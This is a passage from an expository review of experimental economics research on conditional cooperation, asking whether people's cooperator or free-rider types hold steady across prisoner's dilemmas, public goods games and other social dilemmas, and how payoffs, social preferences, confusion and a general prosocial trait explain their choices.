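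Some people may cooperate conditionally because they refuse, on principle, to exploit anyone who has cooperated with them. They should return cooperation whether they could gain a little or a lot by defecting. If people instead weigh their own money against the other person's, the same person should cooperate when defecting gains them little and defect when it gains them more.

### Eight versions of one dilemma

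Baader and colleagues recruited online workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk in 2019 and students in Nottingham in 2021. Of the 290 people who started, 106 workers and 143 students finished. Each person played eight games in random order with the same anonymous partner and learned no results until the end. Before each game, participants answered eight questions about its payoffs, so they were unlikely to overlook what had changed. In every game they answered the usual three questions. The computer then drew one of the eight games for payment and assigned the roles.

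In all eight games, each player earned 500 points if both cooperated. A second mover who defected on a cooperator earned 600 points in four games and 800 in the other four, while the first mover got between 20 and 180. If both defected, each got 200 or 400.

According to the working paper, only 13% of the workers and 10% of the students cooperated conditionally in all eight games. Another 13% of the workers and 19% of the students free-rode in all eight. The rest, 74% of the workers and 71% of the students, changed strategy at least once.

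### How a fixed weight can produce two labels

Suppose a second mover who is at least as well off as the first mover values an outcome at

(1 − ρ) × own payoff + ρ × first mover's payoff,

where ρ is the weight on the first mover's payoff. Let R be what each player earns if both cooperate, T what the second mover earns by defecting on a cooperator, and S what the first mover then gets. Returning cooperation is worth R, because both players earn R. Defecting is worth (1 − ρ)T + ρS, or T − ρ(T − S). The second mover should therefore cooperate if

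ρ > (T − R) / (T − S).

The numerator, T − R, is the second mover's gain from defecting. The denominator, T − S, is that gain plus the first mover's loss, R − S. Baader and colleagues express the gain and loss as shares of R and call them GAIN and LOSS, so the threshold is GAIN / (GAIN + LOSS). For example, if defecting gives the second mover 100 more points and the first mover 480 fewer, the threshold is 100/580, or about 0.17.

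These are the thresholds for all eight games, with the share of people who cooperated conditionally in each:

| Second mover's gain from defecting | First mover's loss | Threshold for ρ | Workers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 480 | 0.17 | 42.5% | 44.1% |
| 100 | 460 | 0.18 | 48.1% | 48.3% |
| 100 | 410 | 0.20 | 35.8% | 37.8% |
| 100 | 320 | 0.24 | 44.3% | 36.4% |
| 300 | 480 | 0.38 | 38.7% | 32.9% |
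| 300 | 460 | 0.39 | 34.9% | 38.5% |
| 300 | 410 | 0.42 | 33.0% | 28.0% |
| 300 | 320 | 0.48 | 27.4% | 32.2% |

Someone with a fixed weight of 0.3 is above the threshold in the first four rows and below it in the last four, so they cooperate conditionally in four games and free-ride in the other four, although how much they care about the other player doesn't change. Anna, who values a cooperator's money at 40% of her own, would do the same. Her weights of 1 and 0.4 become 0.71 and 0.29 when scaled to sum to 1, so her ρ is 0.29.

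The rule also offers an unusual explanation of conditional cooperation. Second movers who care only about people worse off than themselves won't cooperate with a defector, because doing so would lose them money and leave them far behind. They return cooperation because defecting would leave the first mover with very little, not necessarily because they want to repay a kindness.

### How much of the switching comes from the payoffs

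Baader and colleagues compared games that differed in the second mover's gain or the first mover's loss. All 16 comparisons, eight in each sample, went in the direction the rule predicts, but only six were significant at the 5% level. Raising the gain from 100 to 300 points lowered the share of conditional cooperators by about nine percentage points in both samples.

Nine points is a small shift when more than 70% of people changed strategy. If everyone had a fixed weight and never made a mistake, people would only change from conditional cooperation to free-riding as the threshold rose. Leaving aside the few people who also cooperated with defectors, the share who switched could then be no larger than the difference between the highest and lowest percentages in a column of the table. That difference is about 21 points for the workers and 20 for the students, so most of the switching must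 have another cause.

Error could easily explain this much switching. In the imaginary group whose labels were wrong one time in five, only 17% of people (0.8⁸) would get the same label in all eight rounds of an identical game. In this experiment, 26% of the workers and 29% of the students kept one strategy throughout, even though the payoffs changed. The fact that over 70% switched therefore isn't evidence that payoffs change people's types, because about as many might have switched if the payoffs had stayed the same. The direction of the switches is better evidence, since they tended to go the way predicted.

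Another possible explanation for the direction of these changes is that people are selfish but careless. A careless, selfish second mover should make more mistakes when each one loses them little, and so should return cooperation more often when defecting gains only 100 points. Carelessness could also explain the effect of the first mover's loss. First movers who stand to lose more cooperate less often, so the second mover's reply to cooperation is less likely to count, and a mistake in that reply loses fewer points on average. Baader and colleagues showed that a standard model of selfish players who make errors predicts both effects, and they designed a second experiment to distinguish between the two explanations.

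### Sixty-four games and a weight for each person

In June 2022, 194 Nottingham students played 64 games in the laboratory, with 97 of the students as second movers throughout. Second movers chose only how to respond to cooperation. The computer answered defection with defection, as people had done more than 85% of the time in the first experiment. Defecting on a cooperator now paid 400, 600, 800 or 1,000 points, while mutual cooperation still paid 500. In the 16 games where defecting paid only 400, even a selfish second mover should cooperate.

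Those 16 games give an idea of how often people choose by mistake. Second movers cooperated 97% of the time in them, although defecting would have earned them only 100 points less. When defecting earned 600 points, it was the better choice by the same 100 points. If second movers were selfish and made mistakes at the same rate, they should have cooperated in those games about 3% of the time, but they did so far more often. Baader and colleagues treat this as only a first hint, because second movers may have thought their reply was less likely to count in the 600-point games.

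For a fuller test, they asked second movers how likely the first mover was to cooperate and estimated three numbers for each person: the weight ρ, the typical size of the person's errors, and a bias towards cooperating or defecting that did not depend on the payoffs. If q is the person's belief that the first mover will cooperate, the person cooperates when

q × [(T − R) − ρ(T − S)] < bias + random error.

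Without bias or error, this is the same rule as before.

The method can't produce estimates for people whose choices fit a formula perfectly, such as the 12 who always took the larger amount and the 6 who always cooperated. Baader and colleagues obtained estimates for 70 of the 97 people. The average weight was 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and 64 of the 70 had a weight significantly above zero. This average is somewhat too high for the whole group because it leaves out the most selfish people. If the 12 count as zero and the 6 as 0.61, the lowest weight that would explain always cooperating, the average falls to about 0.37.

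The model reproduced 89% of the 70 people's choices, compared with 80% for a version with selfish preferences, bias and error. The difference is about six of each person's 64 choices. Always guessing each person's more common choice was right 67% of the time. Adding a weight was bound to improve the fit a little, because the same choices were used to estimate and test the model. But a measure of fit that penalizes extra parameters also rose, from 0.25 to 0.47, so selfishness and error alone describe most of these people poorly.

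The biases averaged close to zero, but 38 of the 70 people had a significant bias towards defecting, and some others had large biases towards cooperating. Someone with a weight of 0.41 and a strong bias towards defecting will free-ride even in games where the threshold is well below 0.41. So even within this one game, a person's weight is often not enough to work out their type.

Baader and colleagues also checked whether second movers were repaying kindness. A first mover who cooperates when mutual defection would have paid 400 points gives up more than one who cooperates when it would have paid 100. If second movers were repaying kindness, they should weigh the first mover's payoff differently in the two cases. Only 4 of 68 people did so significantly at the 10% level, fewer than the roughly seven expected by chance. Gratitude could still be part of the weight they put on the first mover's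 payoff, because the first mover had cooperated in every case where the reply counted.

### The weight carries over, the label need not

In the published version, Baader and colleagues conclude that conditional cooperation is "not a fixed trait" and call it "a symptom of the interaction between game incentives and underlying social preferences". An experimenter who has labelled Anna a conditional cooperator should therefore not apply the label to a game with different payoffs. Similarly, people who try to lead by example can expect others to follow when there is little to gain by exploiting them, but not necessarily when there is a lot to gain.

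Baader and colleagues think this is compatible with the experiments of Eichenseer and Moser and of Mullett and colleagues, in which people's types in one game helped predict what they did in another. In their view, a conditional cooperator is someone whose weight is above the game's threshold. People above the threshold in one game tend to have high weights, so they are more likely to be above another game's threshold too.

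If that is right, people's ranking by cooperation rate should be more stable than their type labels. *Manipulating attention facilitates cooperation* reports an experiment that fits this pattern. It varied the four payoffs of prisoner's dilemmas, and all four affected how often people cooperated, but people's cooperation rates in the first and second parts of the experiment correlated at 0.9. Averaging over many choices helps to produce such a high correlation, as Epstein argued about personality. People also played the same kind of game in both parts, so the result doesn't show whether the ranking would hold across different games.

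### Testing the rule on two different games

Eichenseer and Moser did not calculate thresholds for their two games, but their payoffs make it possible to do so. The calculation needs a theory of how people weigh several others at once. In 1999 Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed one called inequality aversion, in which people dislike both being behind others and being ahead of them. For two players, the utility of player i is

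- own payoff − α × (other's payoff − own payoff) if i is behind,
- own payoff − β × (own payoff − other's payoff) if i is ahead.

Economists often call α envy and β guilt. With two players, β works exactly like the weight ρ. With more players, Fehr and Schmidt average the payoff gaps between player i and each other player.

In the American prisoner's dilemma, a second mover who defects on a cooperator ends with 30 points while the first mover has none. A second mover who cooperates instead gives up 10 points and eliminates the 30-point gap, so cooperating is worthwhile if β is above 10/30, or 1/3.

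In the public goods game, suppose the other three players have each given 20 tokens, so that a player who gives nothing ends 20 ahead of each of them. Each token he gives lowers his own payoff by 0.6 and raises each of theirs by 0.4, which narrows the gap by one. He should give only if narrowing the gap by one token is worth at least 0.6 tokens to him, which makes 0.6 the threshold for β. If his β is higher, he gives until he has matched the others, because giving more would put him behind.

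The theory therefore allows three patterns:

| Guilt weight β | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Free-rider | Free-rider |
| Between 1/3 and 0.6 | Conditional cooperator | Free-rider |
| Above 0.6 | Conditional cooperator | Conditional cooperator |

The theory predicts that more people will cooperate conditionally in the prisoner's dilemma than in the public goods game, but the opposite happened. It also rules out free-riding in the prisoner's dilemma while cooperating conditionally in the public goods game, yet 44 people did this. Random errors could produce some of those 44 cases, but they would not reverse the predicted difference between the games.

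The rule also predicts poorly when the game stays the same and the experiment changes. Of the students in Verona, 78% cooperated conditionally in a prisoner's dilemma with a threshold of 4/19, or 0.21. Only 37.8% of the Nottingham students did so at a threshold of 0.20. Eichenseer and Moser recruited workers from the same website as Baader and colleagues, within months of each other. At a threshold of 1/3, 57.8% of Eichenseer and Moser's workers cooperated conditionally, compared with between 36% and 48% of Baader and colleagues' workers at thresholds below 0.25. Playing eight games in a row, with questions about the payoffs before each, may have made people more calculating. The threshold is better for predicting which games in an experiment will produce more cooperation than for predicting how much cooperation there will be.

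### What could rescue the account

Guilt may grow faster than the gap. If it grows with the square of the gap, the first few tokens relieve the most guilt, and people give part of what the others give, as many of the Americans did. This assumption makes the theory more realistic but doesn't reverse its prediction. The largest gap is 30 points in the prisoner's dilemma and only 20 in the public goods game, so it still takes less guilt to return cooperation than to give the first token.

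Changing how people combine the gaps works better. Suppose they feel full guilt towards each of the other three players instead of averaging it. Each token contributed then narrows three gaps by one, and the threshold in the public goods game falls to 0.6/3, or 0.2. That is below the prisoner's dilemma threshold of 1/3, so the theory predicts the switches that Eichenseer and Moser observed. But it also implies that anyone with a weight above 1/3 would rather destroy a token than stay ahead of three people, because destroying it narrows all three gaps. And no way of combining payoffs can explain why people in Mullett and colleagues' experiment chose differently when both formats paid the same.

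The remaining explanations don't involve the payoffs. Eichenseer and Moser suspect that some people misunderstood the contribution table. If so, the theory may still be right about those who understood the table.

People may also lean towards giving when they fill in a table and towards defecting when they have only two options. The model that Baader and colleagues estimated could be extended to allow for this, since it already includes a bias for each person. If each person had a separate bias for each format, their weight could be the same in both games even though the cooperation rates differ. But economists would then have to measure the bias in a new format before using the weight to predict choices there.

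### Using weights from one game to predict another

Much of this argument is indirect, because Baader and colleagues estimated weights and tested them in the same game. Blanco and colleagues had earlier run a more demanding test, in which they measured people's weights in one game and used them to predict the same people's choices in others. They tested 72 students at Royal Holloway, University of London, in 2005 and analysed the 61 whose choices were consistent enough to yield weights.

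To measure guilt, Blanco and colleagues asked each student to make 21 choices between £20 for themselves with nothing for a partner and the same amount for both, which ranged from £0 to £20 each. A student who takes the £20 over £11 each, but prefers £12 each to the £20, is indifferent at about £11.50. That student would give up £8.50 to close a gap of £20, so β, the measure of guilt, is 8.5/20, or about 0.43. To measure envy, they used the ultimatum game, because people who dislike being behind reject low offers. In this game, one player proposes how to divide £20, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything.

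In their two-person public goods game, players got back 70 pence of each pound they contributed. Giving a pound therefore cost 30 pence and narrowed the gap by a pound, so the threshold for β was 0.3. The theory predicted that the twenty students with a β below 0.3 would give nothing, whatever they expected from the other player. Seventeen students gave nothing, which appears to support the theory.

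However, 10 of the 17 students who gave nothing had a β high enough for them to give. Of the 20 students with a low β, 13 gave something (65%), compared with 31 of the 41 with a higher β (76%), and the difference was not significant. Matching the number of free-riders in a group is thus a weak test of whether preferences carry over, because the number can be right even when the predictions about individuals are little better than guesses.

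The sequential prisoner's dilemma in the same experiment had the same threshold of 0.3, since defecting on a cooperator gained the second mover £3 and cost the first mover £7. By the rule, the 41 students (67%) with a β above 0.3 should have returned cooperation, but only 38% of all students did. Blanco and colleagues mention one case in which the weights failed to predict how the group behaved overall but still had some power to predict individuals, and this game fits that description. If many students with high weights were biased towards defecting, fewer students would have cooperated than the rule predicted, but those with higher weights could still have cooperated more often than the rest.

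### More carry-over in Denmark and Zurich

Hedegaard, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Preferences Explain Individual Behavior Across Games and Time*, reached a more favourable conclusion with a much larger and more varied sample. They invited a random selection of Danes to a series of online experiments and measured the preferences of 885 people with 14 choices between 50 kroner each for two people and an unequal division. The unequal division favoured the person deciding in half of the choices and the other person in the rest. They used the points at which people switched to calculate one weight for when a person is ahead and another for when the person is behind.

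The main analysis included the 650 people whose answers were consistent enough. About a third were altruists, who would pay to help another person whether they were ahead or behind. Another 23% would pay to help the other person when ahead and to harm them when behind, as inequality aversion implies, and 20% were selfish.

Hedegaard and colleagues then used the weights to predict choices in two games. In a trust game, the second mover could keep 90 kroner and leave 20 for a person who had trusted him, or keep 40 and leave 80. In a public goods game with four players, people also said how much they expected the others to give. The researchers could therefore make a specific prediction for each person, which had not been possible in London. People who cared about someone worse off were more likely to honour trust and gave more to the pot. The weights mattered more than any of 21 other characteristics,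 including age, income, intelligence and personality. The public goods game took place more than a year before the 14 choices, so the link cannot come from people remembering what they had just done.

The Danish and London results may be more alike than their conclusions. With 61 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.25 to be significant at the 5% level, but with 650 people about 0.08 is enough. Among the London students with a β above 0.3, the correlation between guilt and contributions was 0.10, which was far from significant but would have been significant in a sample the size of the Danish one. A weight that predicts better than many other measures may still be a weak predictor, because those measures may predict very little, as the personality and attitude scores did in Verona.

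Better measurement may also have helped. People who reject a low offer in an ultimatum game may be angry at the person who made it, so rejections don't measure only how much they dislike being behind. When the Danes made their choices, they were not reacting to an earlier move by the other person and did not have to guess what the other would do. A standard dictator game, in which one person divides a sum of money, did not predict the Danes' behaviour well, which also suggests that the result depends on how researchers measure the weights.

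Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, likewise estimated how people weigh others' payoffs and included a separate term for reciprocity. According to Hedegaard and colleagues, the students divided into strong altruists, moderate altruists and people who dislike earning less than others, and the estimated weights predicted their behavior in a trust game and in a game of reward and punishment. But a second mover in a trust game chooses between two divisions of money, much like the choices economists use to estimate such weights.

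Contributions to a shared pot are harder to predict, and the results depend partly on whether people have to guess what others will do. Hedegaard and colleagues cite an experiment by Teyssier (2012), who measured inequality aversion in the same way as Blanco and colleagues. Inequality aversion explained contributions in a public goods game when players moved one after another, but not when they all chose at once.

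## Telling misunderstanding apart from cooperation

A contribution table shows how much people care about others only if they know that giving costs them money. Suppose Frank wants to earn as much as he can but mistakes the public goods game for a joint investment that pays off if enough people put money in. He enters 15 tokens in the row where the others give 15 on average, and zero in the row where they give nothing. His table looks the same as Anna's, so he counts as a conditional cooperator.

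Frank could hardly make the same mistake in Eichenseer and Moser's prisoner's dilemma. If the first mover sends, Frank gets 30 points for keeping and 20 for sending, so he keeps. He is therefore classed as a free-rider in the prisoner's dilemma and a conditional cooperator in the public goods game, although he was selfish in both. If many people are like Frank, most switches between the two games should go in this direction. Among the Americans, 44 people switched this way and 4 switched the other way. But a general tendency to give when filling in a table would produce the same pattern. The confusion hypothesis also predicts that the people who switch will be those who misunderstand the pot, and that fewer will switch once someone has explained it to them.

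### Playing with computers

If Frank's partners were computers, he would fill in the same table, because he was never thinking about anyone else's earnings. Anna should give nothing to computers, because nobody would benefit. *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments* (Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West, 2016) tested 72 people this way and found the same types as in games between humans. About half were conditional cooperators (Katuščák and Miklánek, 2020, *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games?*), as in Zurich. People who gave more to computers tended to give more to humans, and people who misunderstood how to maximize their earnings cooperated more. In a news release, *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), Burton-Chellew doubted that there are "fundamentally different social-types of people" and proposed studying when people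 cooperate instead of who does.

The 72 people had filled in a table only for computers, so the comparison with humans relied on other people's tables from earlier experiments. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, therefore had 845 people in Lausanne fill in one table for human partners and one for computers. Both tables used the Zurich payoffs, and players could earn real money from each. For the computer table, players read in the instructions that each computer would give a random amount and that only the player would earn anything. Before starting, they clicked a button to confirm that they understood they were in a group with the computer only.

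| | With humans | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 638 (76%) | 580 (69%) |
| Free-riders | 84 (10%) | 140 (17%) |
| Others | 123 (15%) | 125 (15%) |
| Average entry, out of 20 | 6.8 | 6.0 |

Of the 845 people, 550 conditionally cooperated with both humans and computers. Only 61 (7%) conditionally cooperated with humans and gave computers nothing, which is what Anna should do.

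Some people may have copied their answers from one table to the other, but this can't explain the whole result. In one part of the experiment, 356 people filled in the tables one after the other without knowing that a second was coming. In the first table, 74% of those who began with humans were conditional cooperators, as were 73% of those who began with computers. Free-riding was less common with humans (7%) than with computers (15%), so some people evidently cared who their partners were.

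From these counts, Cohen's kappa between the human and computer labels is about 0.65. That is roughly twice the agreement between the Americans' two games (0.32), or between two tables that the same students filled in months apart (0.37). Switching from human to computer partners thus seems to change a player's label less than switching from a public goods game to a prisoner's dilemma. Kappa may be this high partly because many of the Lausanne players saw both tables on one screen. Still, the result suggests that labels can be much more reliable within one sitting than over several months. If labels in both of the Americans' games had a reliability of 0.65, Spearman's correction would raise the agreement between the games only to about 0.5, not to 0.86.

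The high kappa also complicates Burton-Chellew's doubts about types, because it suggests that the Lausanne players differed from one another in a repeatable way. But they may have differed in how they understood the game rather than in how much they cared about others. If Frank misreads the table in the same way each time, he will be classified as a conditional cooperator each time. Confusion can therefore make types look more stable than they are within one game and less stable than they are across games.

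Burton-Chellew and colleagues also gave some players tables with amounts already entered, which they were free to change. When playing with computers, 30% of 64 people free-rode if every row started at zero, and one person in 64 did if every row started at 20 tokens. With human partners, 14% free-rode if the rows started at zero, and nobody did if they started at 20. People who knew what they wanted to contribute would have changed the entries, unless they thought it wasn't worth the effort.

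### Other reasons to give to a computer

People may give to computers without sharing Frank's mistake. They may follow a habit of matching others that they learned outside the laboratory, or treat the machine like a person. *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* reports that first movers in a prisoner's dilemma cooperated about as often with a computer as with a human, but defected 16% more against a roulette wheel. Those players knew nothing about how the computer made its choices. In Lausanne, players knew that the computers chose at random, like a roulette wheel, so they had less reason to treat the computers like people.

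Players may also drift towards whatever number they see in each row, an effect called anchoring. Someone who can't follow the payoffs may not realise that the computers earn nothing. If so, the computer table doesn't distinguish Anna from Frank.

Burton-Chellew and colleagues reply that if habit makes people give to machines, it could also make them give to anonymous strangers, and then the table would not measure concern for others in either case. This is a good objection to using the table to measure altruism. It matters less for stability, because someone who matches the others out of habit in every public goods game has a lasting disposition, whether or not it is generous.

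### Asking players what pays

Detemple, Kosfeld and Kröll disagreed in a 2019 manuscript titled *Confusion does not explain conditional cooperation in public-goods experiments*. Eichenseer and Moser cited the manuscript, then still unpublished, when they suggested that confused players may look like cooperators in the contribution table. Both claims can be true, since some conditional cooperators can be confused even if most are not.

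*Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) later provided evidence for the conclusion in the manuscript's title. Wang and colleagues repeated the 2016 experiment with changes, and players had to answer ten control questions correctly, with feedback, before they could start. Afterwards, players were asked how much they should contribute to earn the most if the others had given 30 units in total. Only 2.5% of players in one study and 4% in the other failed to give the correct answer, zero. Wang and colleagues conclude that social preferences drive giving to humans, and that social norms may be the main reason for giving to computers.

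In the second study, they also asked the question from the 2016 experiment, whether a player's most profitable contribution depends on what the others contribute. It does not, but Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments* that 74% of the same players got this wrong. They argue that anyone who understands the game should get both questions right. Some players may believe, for instance, that their contribution can influence the others within the round.

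Neither question is a perfect test. A player's earnings depend on what the others give, even though the best choice doesn't, so some people who answered "yes" may have understood the game but misread the question. The question about 30 units covers only one level of giving, so someone who thinks contributing earns them more once the others give enough could answer zero at that level and still fill in a table like Frank's.

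In larger studies, the share of confused players falls between these extremes. Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström (2017) asked 2,042 people a question similar to the one about 30 units. According to Strømland and colleagues, about 40% got it wrong despite having passed a quiz, and the mix of types differed substantially between those who understood and those who did not. Wang and colleagues found no significant link between understanding and type, but with only 72 people they could easily have missed one.

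The full test had six paid questions, some about what is best for the player and some about what is best for the group. In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) recommend such a test because it shows the direction of people's mistakes. They also object that Wang and colleagues claim their control questions reduced confusion but never ran a group with fewer questions. In *Reply to Strømland et al.*, Wang and colleagues maintain that experimenters should minimize confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation.

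*Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (Isler, Gächter and colleagues, 2021) provides perhaps the best evidence on how much misunderstanding affects contributions. In the study, 3,653 people played a public goods game once in groups of four, with 10 tokens each, and were then paid for correct answers about it. Only 44.2% knew which choice would earn them the most when the game involved giving to the pot, compared with 61.8% when it involved taking from a pot that was already full.

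Across both versions, people who knew the selfish choice still gave, or left in the pot, 6.1 tokens on average, compared with 6.6 among those who didn't know it. A selfish person who understands the game gives nothing, whatever he expects from others, so most of this cooperation can't come from Frank's mistake. Not knowing what was best for the group had a larger effect, in the opposite direction. People who got that question wrong contributed 5.1 tokens, compared with 7.0 among those who got it right. Confusion can therefore make a cooperative person look selfish, as well as the reverse.

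### Checks an experimenter can add

Control questions are the usual safeguard against misunderstanding, but Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West found that passing them doesn't guarantee understanding. Asking people whether they understood is even less informative. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the task, far below the error rates in most of the tests in which participants were paid for correct answers or asked directly about the best choice.

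An experimenter can also include a game in which cooperating is best for everyone, so that neither selfish nor generous players have a reason to hold back. *A deflationary approach to economic games* describes public goods games in which players earned the most by giving everything. Players gave more than usual but not everything, and they still saw the others as competitors. Some players evidently give too little because they misjudge the game.

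A third check is to give players computer partners. *The Black Box as a Control for Payoff-Based Learning in Economic Games* (Burton-Chellew and West, 2022) describes a version with no partners, in which players put virtual coins into a "black box", so that they aren't tempted to treat a computer as a person. Computer partners would be most useful for comparing the games if players faced them in both. Someone who matches computers in the table but defects on one in the prisoner's dilemma would be a good candidate for Frank.

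Researchers can also test for misunderstanding by changing the game so that matching others' contributions leaves everyone worse off. When Fallucchi and colleagues did this in Norwich, nearly all of the participants who usually matched stopped. Blind copying therefore can't explain most conditional cooperation, at least when the screen shows what each token will earn.

The most direct check is to tell some players which strategies pay best and compare them with the rest. *Cooperation and confusion in public goods games* reports that this did not significantly change players' contribution tables or their later contributions. If many players had been contributing because they misunderstood which strategies pay best, the tables would have changed.

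### How much instability confusion can explain

Mullett and colleagues come closest to testing whether confused people are the ones who switch between formats. As a check, they excluded the 37 people, out of 114, who had got a practice question wrong or had chosen the worse option in a grid where one option was better for everybody. This clearly removed careless players, because defections in the stag hunt, where a second mover has no good reason to defect, fell from 14% to 1% against three other players and from 10% to 1% against one.

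Preference reversals, however, fell only from 28% to 26%. This implies that the 37 people reversed in about 32% of their choices, compared with 26% for everyone else. If they had reversed no more often than the others, there would have been about 89 reversals instead of 95, so the problems the check caught account for about 6% of the reversals. Carelessness and gross misunderstanding therefore explain very little of the disagreement between the two formats, though the check may have missed people like Frank, who can do the arithmetic in a practice question without seeing that giving never pays.

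For the Americans, the answer depends on how one measures confusion. Of the 78 people who free-rode in the prisoner's dilemma, 51 gave something in the public goods game. Suppose all 78 were selfish and as likely to misunderstand the pot as the people in each of these studies:

| Measure of confusion | Share who got it wrong | Equivalent among the 78 |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' question about 30 units | 4% | 3 |
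| Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström's question | about 40% | 31 |
| Isler and colleagues' question, giving version | 56% | 44 |
| The 2016 question, asked by Wang and colleagues | 74% | 58 |

Confusion could account for almost none of the 51 people by the first measure, and for all of them by the last. The higher figures favor the confusion hypothesis because they assume that every selfish player who gets the question wrong also gives to the pot. Isler and colleagues found only a small difference in contributions between people who knew the selfish choice and people who didn't. Confusion probably explains some of the Americans' switches, but we can't tell which ones from the control questions, because everyone eventually passed them.

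Confusion may also contribute to the drift towards free-riding in repeated games, if people gradually learn that giving loses them money. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated information about players' own earnings from information about what others gave, and attributed the drift to the information about earnings. Bayer, Renner and Sausgruber (2012) found that simple learning could not produce the usual pattern of contributions. Learning from results also can't explain the drift in Magdeburg, where people saw no results until they left the study.

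Labels also changed often in the prisoner's dilemmas that Baader and colleagues used and in those from the experiment with Verona students. These games are hard to misunderstand, so many people would still change type even if every player understood the contribution table perfectly.

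## Looking for one general trait across many games and outside the laboratory

How people play a public goods game partly predicts how they play a prisoner's dilemma. This could be because some people are generally more willing to make sacrifices for others, or because the two games are similar. To find out which, researchers have the same people play many different games and compare their choices with how they behave outside the laboratory.

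### How factor analysis works

Suppose a person's score in each game reflects their general level of prosociality, along with other things such as beliefs, habits specific to the game and error. Factor analysis estimates each game's loading, which is the correlation between this general trait and people's scores in the game. The square of the loading is the share of the variance in those scores that the trait accounts for.

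If the games have nothing in common except the general trait, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their loadings on that trait. For example, two games with loadings of 0.7 and 0.6 should correlate at 0.42.

This makes the idea of a single trait testable. Four games have six correlations between them, but a single-trait model has only four loadings to reproduce them. If two of the games correlate much more strongly than their loadings allow, they share something that the other games lack, and the researcher needs a second factor. With three games there are three correlations and three loadings, so one trait can fit almost any set of positive correlations, and a good fit is almost no evidence that a single trait exists.

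A single trait can also fit the correlations between games perfectly and still explain little of the behavior in each. If four games each had a loading of 0.3 on the trait, every pair would correlate at 0.09, and the trait would account for 9% of the variance in each game.

### The cooperative phenotype

Yamagishi, Mifune and colleagues (2013), in *Is behavioral pro-sociality game-specific?*, had the same people play two prisoner's dilemmas, both roles of a trust game, a dictator game and a faith game, in which a player chooses between a sure payment and whatever a dictator has decided to give. Several months separated any two games, so people were unlikely to be copying their earlier answers. Their behavior was strongly consistent across the games. People who cooperated more also expected more cooperation from others, so the consistency may come partly from how people see other players as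 well as how much they care about them.

*Personality predicts social preferences* (Brocklebank, 2011) reports similar consistency among 67 people who played 12 games twice, two weeks apart. Their choices the two times correlated at 0.84, and a single dimension underlay their choices in the games and their answers to six questions about what other players would do.

Alexander Peysakhovich, Martin Nowak and David Rand coined the term "cooperative phenotype" in 2014, after experiments with more than 1,400 people. *Does Cooperation in the Laboratory Reflect the Operation of a Broad Trait?* (McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues, 2018) describes the main test, in which 576 people played one round each of a dictator game, a public goods game and both roles of a trust game, along with several games in which they could punish others. The cooperative choices loaded on one factor and the punishments on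 another, so someone who pays to punish a free-rider does not necessarily contribute. People who gave more in the games also endorsed cooperative values more strongly, but they did not report behaving more cooperatively in the past.

Reigstad and colleagues extended the work to more than 7,000 people in Norway, Sweden, Austria and the United States. Their Norwegian sample played four games in which people could be generous, though not everyone played all four. The last one in this table was a dictator game in which the least generous of three people could lose money as a punishment:

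| | Dictator game | Public goods game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public goods game** | 0.22 | | |
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 0.05 | 0.13 | |
| **Dictator game with punishment** | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.12 |

All the correlations are positive, and all except the correlation of 0.05 are statistically significant. Punishing was almost unrelated to cooperating in the other games, as in the American data. Giving in the dictator game correlated with contributions to the public good at 0.31 among Americans, 0.13 among Austrians and 0.12 among Swedes. The Americans were adults answering online and the others were students in a laboratory, so the higher American correlation may not be due to country.

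Reigstad and colleagues conclude that a general disposition captures human motivation well, but their results suggest a weaker conclusion, at least for the prisoner's dilemma. A single factor fits the six Norwegian correlations to within about 0.05, but its loadings are roughly 0.44 for the dictator game, 0.48 for the public goods game, 0.54 for the version with punishment and only 0.20 for the prisoner's dilemma. The trait would then account for between a fifth and a third of the differences between people in the first three games and about 4% in the prisoner's dilemma.

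Having only two options explains little of this, because cutting a continuous inclination into two equal halves lowers a correlation by only about a fifth, which would turn 0.16 into 0.13. Timing and beliefs probably matter more. The Norwegians played the prisoner's dilemma about four months after the public goods game and chose without knowing what the other player would do. Eichenseer and Moser's participants, whose labels correlated at 0.40 or more, played the two games within minutes of each other and answered as second movers in both.

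Reigstad and colleagues also used the four months to test stability over time. They called people "defectors" if they had given nothing in either of the first two games, then looked at how the same people behaved in the two later ones. On average, defectors cooperated about 30% of the time or gave about 30% of the money, compared with about 50% for people who had given something and about 60% for people who had given everything. The American figures were 21%, 50% and 60%. Defectors remained less generous than the rest in the later, different games, but many of them did give.

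A second measure makes people look more stable than they were. Reigstad and colleagues put each person's average generosity on a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted the difference between the two occasions from 1. By this measure, 70.8% of people were highly stable, scoring above 0.67. But if the two averages had been unrelated and spread evenly over the scale, about 55% of people would have scored that high by chance, and more if most people gave middling amounts.

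### One trait or one for each game

If people play only one round of each game, researchers can't separate a general trait from traits specific to each game, because they can't tell anything specific to a game from error. McAuliffe and colleagues therefore had 276 people in Miami play six rounds as dictators, six as first movers in a trust game and six as second movers, who decide how much to return.

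A model with a single trait fitted these 18 decisions badly. It scored 0.163 on a common measure of misfit, where values below about 0.06 count as good. A model with a separate trait for each of the three kinds of decision scored 0.034. The single-trait model was likely to fit badly, since six rounds of one game are bound to have more in common with each other than with rounds of another game. The more interesting result is that the three traits were highly correlated, at between 0.53 and 0.63.

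McAuliffe and colleagues then extracted a general factor, using the money that people returned in the trust game as the reference measure. They chose this measure because they thought more social norms apply to returning money than to the other two decisions. The general factor is by definition the reliable part of what people returned, so it is less general than its name suggests. The model fits exactly as well with either of the other decisions as the reference, so the data can't show that this was the right choice.

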